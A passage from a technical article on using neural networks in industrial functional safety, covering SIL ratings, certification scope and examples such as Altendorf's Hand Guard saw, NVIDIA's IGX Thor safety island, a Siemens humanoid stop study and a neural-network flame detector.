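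The fraction rises from 95% to just under 99%, close to the value at which a complex chip can reach SIL 3 without a second channel, but undetected dangerous failures also rise from 50 to 10,050 FIT. The PFH limit would still rule out SIL 3, but a reader looking only at the fraction could wrongly conclude that the design hardly needs redundancy.

Fire and gas detection offers a better model. A gas detector can work perfectly and still miss a leak that drifts past it. For this reason, an industry report described in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) keeps sensor coverage separate from the probability of equipment failure and combines the two only when judging the whole system.

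The specifications for safety-related sensors take a similar approach. IEC (2019) emphasizes how dependably a sensor detects people and defines tests for environmental influences. Part 3 (IEC, 2023) covers algorithms that help a sensor reach the required detection capability and provide confidence information. A confidence monitor fits into these specifications as part of the sensor's ability to detect people. The work continues with *Varnost strojev* (IEC, 2026), a draft European standard based on Part 1.

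Until a standard settles the question, it is safer to use diagnostic coverage only for hardware failures and to enter prediction errors separately in the calculation, with the measured share that the monitor flags.

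## How are neural networks being used in industrial safety today?

Most companies avoid rating a network's errors by basing the safety claim on another part of the machine. The network detects people or plans movements, while a separately assessed conventional channel stops the machine. A few products are certified for a safety function that depends on a learned detector, but the certified failure rate can leave out the detector's mistakes.

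### A saw that looks for hands

Hand Guard, from the German saw maker Altendorf, uses cameras and a learned detector to detect hands near the blade of a sliding table saw. When it detects a hand in danger, it lowers the blade below the table within a fraction of a second. IFA (2024), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, tested it with different skin colours, tattoos, dirty hands, lighting and hand positions. According to Altendorf, the system also had to work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres a second and meet performance level c, which already applied to such saws.

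Hand Guard passed, but IFA classed it as an assistance system instead of a protective device. To count as a protective device, it would have to recognise every hand in every work situation, and IFA considers this impossible to prove for machine learning. A light curtain can meet such a strict requirement because anything large enough to block a beam triggers it. Because Hand Guard is only an assistance system, the saw keeps its ordinary blade guard, and the certificate covers the machine as a whole. If the detector misses a hand, the operator still has the protection of an ordinary saw, provided the guard is in place. IFA notes that operators often adjust the guard incorrectly, which is one reason for adding the cameras.

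The saw also tests the detector at every start. The blade won't turn until the system has detected both of the operator's hands. The right answer is known in advance, as it is for the stored test images in the Turin method, so the test can reveal a broken camera or a glove that the detector doesn't recognise. It can't show whether the detector will recognise the same hand in an awkward position halfway through a cut.

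Altendorf also publishes a comparison of two saw safety systems by the research institute Fraunhofer IPA, in which only the camera-based system avoided damage to the test specimens in every test (Altendorf Group's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems*). This is good evidence for the conditions tested, but it doesn't change the product's classification as a safety assistance system, which is how Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) still described it in spring 2026.

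### An envelope around a learned controller

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project for the Japanese company Hitachi in which a simulated robot arm carries a cube to a target while a worker enters the shared space in various ways. A planner trained by trial and error chooses the arm's path, but this training does not guarantee that the path is safe.

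Fraunhofer IKS therefore surrounds the planner with an "AI Safety Envelope". Its engineers first listed the ways in which the planner could cause harm, then added what they call self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures to reduce those risks while the robot is running. The planner and envelope together are meant to behave as a reliable subsystem, even though the planner alone is unreliable. The design follows the approach to risk reduction in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

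The engineers ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the cube at its target. Each measure made the robot safer, and combining them all worked better than using any one alone. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no percentages. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, the rule of three would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, and only for conditions like the simulated ones.

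### NVIDIA's separate safety processor

NVIDIA sells IGX Thor, a computer for robots and industrial machines, with safety software called Halos. The computer has 128 GB of memory, about 250,000 times the RAM of the larger STM32 board, so this design suits a warehouse better than a battery-powered sensor.

The chip has a main processor for the neural networks and a "safety island", a small group of processors with its own power supply, clocks and connections. NVIDIA describes how a system with cameras mounted around a warehouse uses them:

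1. Networks on the main processor detect and track people and vehicles. They report events, such as a person entering a loading area.
2. Another program combines events from several cameras. It discards late events and passes on only those with high confidence.
3. The Safety AI Monitor checks the pictures for unfamiliar conditions, blocked cameras and lost connections.
4. A decision program on the safety island receives the events and alerts. It can stop the robot, change its speed or switch the robot's own safety functions on and off.

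The safety island also collects hardware error signals from the rest of the chip, with help from a separate microcontroller on the circuit board (NVIDIA). The safety processors can therefore respond if the main processor fails. But the island can't detect that a network has missed a worker, because it receives events and doesn't examine the images. The confidence requirement in step 2 can add to these misses by discarding correct but low-confidence detections of people.

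In NVIDIA's main example, an autonomous forklift loads a trailer. The forklift's own sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras find nobody in the loading area, the decision program temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard safety system. If the networks miss a worker, that protection stays off, whereas the saw's blade guard stays in place even if a hand is missed.

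The forklift design therefore depends heavily on the Safety AI Monitor. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* introduced this monitor as a preview that runs only on the graphics processor. That processor is part of the main processor complex, so the same fault could affect both the detector and its monitor.

#### Certified, inspected or announced

NVIDIA's wording makes it easy to mistake an inspection for a certificate. The table separates the two.

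| Part | Status in 2026 | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| Halos Core, the base software | NVIDIA states that it is certified to automotive standards | The software platform, which is in early access for robots |
| IGX Thor hardware | NVIDIA lists a TÜV Rheinland inspection report and describes the chip as "compatible up to" SIL 2, or SIL 3 for the safety island | Hardware failures |
| Trailer-loading example | TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept | A design, not a finished forklift |
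| Warehouse camera software | Early access, with some features unsuitable for production | No certificate stated |
| Person detection for Agility's humanoid, Digit | Agility is integrating IGX Thor and Halos | Certification still to come |

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls IGX "certified hardware" but refers readers to the assessment documents for the exact configuration and scope. Even a SIL 3 certificate for the safety island would not show how often a neural network on the main processor fails to detect a person.

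NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab. The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) from ANAB, the US accreditation board, lists the lab as a "second party" body, meaning it has an interest in the products it inspects. The lab reviews documents to check whether a customer has followed NVIDIA's safety requirements, which draw on IEC 61508 and other standards. The customer then takes the results to an outside certification company, which makes the final decision.

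The industrial computer maker Advantech (2026) announced in June that its IGX-based MIC-735 was "advancing toward" validation by this lab. In the same announcement, Advantech calls the computer officially certified by NVIDIA, but that certificate covers performance, security and compatibility with NVIDIA's software and doesn't give the computer a SIL.

### A humanoid that falls when the power goes off

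Cutting the power is the simplest safe stop for most machines, but a walking humanoid would fall and could injure someone. In the August 2026 study *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers examined how much of a humanoid's stop function existing methods can rate. Their robot, a Unitree G1, carried small cubes between two stations in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres.

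When someone breaks the light curtain on the cell's open side or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless stop command to the robot. The engineers divide this chain into detection, evaluation and reaction. To show how the ratings work, they use the ordinary Siemens emergency stop mentioned earlier:

| Part of the chain | Ordinary machine | Dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid |
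|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.1 × 10^-10 | Existing methods can rate it |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.0 × 10^-9 | Existing methods can rate it |
| Reaction | Two switches that cut the power | 1.5 × 10^-9 | No failure rate available |

The ordinary chain totals 7.4 × 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour, well below the SIL 3 limit of 10^-7. The humanoid can't use the two power switches, so its reaction depends on the onboard computer receiving the command and on the balance controller bringing the robot to a stand. The computer isn't designed for safety functions, and nobody has established the balance controller's failure rate. The engineers therefore make no SIL claim for the complete robot. They would also have to recalculate the first two rows for the parts in their own cell.

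Even with a working balance controller, a humanoid robot can't always stop at once. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first, because braking too hard can push it over. Unlike a machine with its power off, a humanoid still needs energy and a working controller after it has stopped.

#### How far away the light curtain must be

The longest times in the study add up as follows:

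11 ms (curtain) + 10 ms (input) + 40 ms (controller) + 192 ms (wireless) + 20 ms (reception) + 1,000 ms (stop) = 1,273 ms

The study gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. The delays add up to that only if the wireless delay is 39 ms, the longest listed for normal operation. With the 192 ms that may pass before the system detects a lost connection, the total is 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.0 metres in 1.27. The curtain has to be at least that far from the hazard, with extra distance for a person reaching through it and for the robot walking towards it. Even without the extra distance, both figures are greater than the shorter side of the cell.

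The engineers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With twelve successes in twelve trials, we can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 22%. The engineers have yet to test how reliably the robot stops when a person enters.

The robot also has a LiDAR system that stops it in front of obstacles, but the engineers leave this system out of the safety claim. They also discuss a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop without falling. The monitor could trigger the stop earlier, but it outputs a probability that the stop will work and has no certified failure rate.

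Agility's humanoid robot Digit already uses a powered stop, in which the motors keep their power until it can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* says Digit's safety controller provides functions at performance level d. That level doesn't measure how reliably the robot keeps its balance. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that the company aims to sell robots that can work close to people from early 2027.

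### Certificates that depend on a learned detector

At least one flame detector that uses a neural network has been certified for use up to SIL 3. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) describes a device that measures infrared radiation and uses a neural network to distinguish fires from sunlight, welding and hot objects. FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) rates the FL4000H for use up to SIL 3 as a single detector. The rating applies only to its analogue output and only in low-demand safety functions, which are needed no more than once a year.

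The certificate gives a probability of 2.4 × 10^-5, or about 1 in 42,000, that the detector fails when needed. The listed hardware failure rates are enough to reproduce this figure. A hidden failure lasts on average half the 90 days between tests, or 1,080 hours, plus 4 hours for repair. A failure that the self-checks detect lasts only the 4 hours:

PFD = λ_DU · 1,084 + λ_DD · 4

PFD = 1.28 × 10^-8 · 1,084 + 2.5 × 10^-6 · 4 = 2.4 × 10^-5

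PFD is the average probability of failure on demand. The certified PFD includes only hardware failures and excludes fires that the network fails to recognise. If the network missed one fire in 1,000, the true probability of failure would be more than 40 times the certified value.

PROCESS Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry* reports a separate certificate for flame detection under EN 54-10, a European standard for flame detectors. As with the gas detectors described earlier, one assessment covers equipment failure and the other covers detection, and a plant operator needs both.

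The device also signals when it has no valid reading, so the control room can distinguish a detector that has found no fire from one that can't detect one. It tests its critical electronics every second and its optical path every two minutes. In the version without HART digital communication, an output of 4.3 milliamperes means ready, 20 means fire, 2 means a problem in the optical path, and 0 means an internal fault.

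#### A camera at SIL 1

The closest match to the camera above the robot arm is a sensor that the Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025). It uses AI to detect people in a danger zone and stop the machine. Invanta says it is the first camera sensor of its kind certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the standard.

A buyer should ask whether the SIL 1 calculation includes people the network fails to detect. If it does, and 10 people enter an hour, the sensor must miss no more than about one person in a million. If it covers only hardware failures and the development process, the buyer still needs a measured miss rate for the specific factory.

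Cameras can reach higher safety levels with simpler detection methods. TÜV SÜD certified Pilz's camera-based guard for press brakes, machines that bend sheet metal, at performance level e and SIL 3. The certificate lists the standard for devices that detect an object when it interrupts light, a method that doesn't require recognising a hand.

More certificates for learned detectors may follow. EU machinery rules require independent assessment for some machine learning, and *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* describes DTI's service for this, with a camera that detects people around robots as an example. But a certificate with "AI" in its title may cover only a company's procedures. The first certificate that TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued under ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification for AI safety, covers management processes at the carmaker Dongfeng.

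### Inspection and condition monitoring

Factories can use neural networks more freely where a wrong prediction only wastes time or material. Suppose a camera inspects 10,000 metal parts a day and flags 2% as doubtful. If a worker needs 30 seconds to check each of the 200 flagged parts, they will spend 100 minutes a day on these checks.

The factory can also use costs to set the confidence threshold. If a second check costs €0.20 and a defective part that reaches a customer costs €20, the formula given earlier yields a threshold of 0.99.

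True labels are also easier to get because workers can inspect the parts after the prediction. If they also check 300 randomly chosen parts that the camera accepted and find no errors, the factory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted parts are wrong. They could do this in an afternoon, while the camera above the robot arm would need 34 years of failure-free testing for SIL 1. The difference is mainly due to the much looser error limit, which is acceptable because a scratched part doesn't injure anyone.

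Delays and false alarms also have minor consequences in condition monitoring. Detecting the damaged fans described earlier a few minutes late hardly matters, and a false alarm only leads to a technician's visit.

The consequences of an error matter more than the type of task. If an inspected part belongs in a car's brakes, or a monitored fan removes explosive gas, an undetected fault can injure someone. The factory then needs another safeguard, such as a pressure test for every brake part or a gas detector that shuts down the plant.
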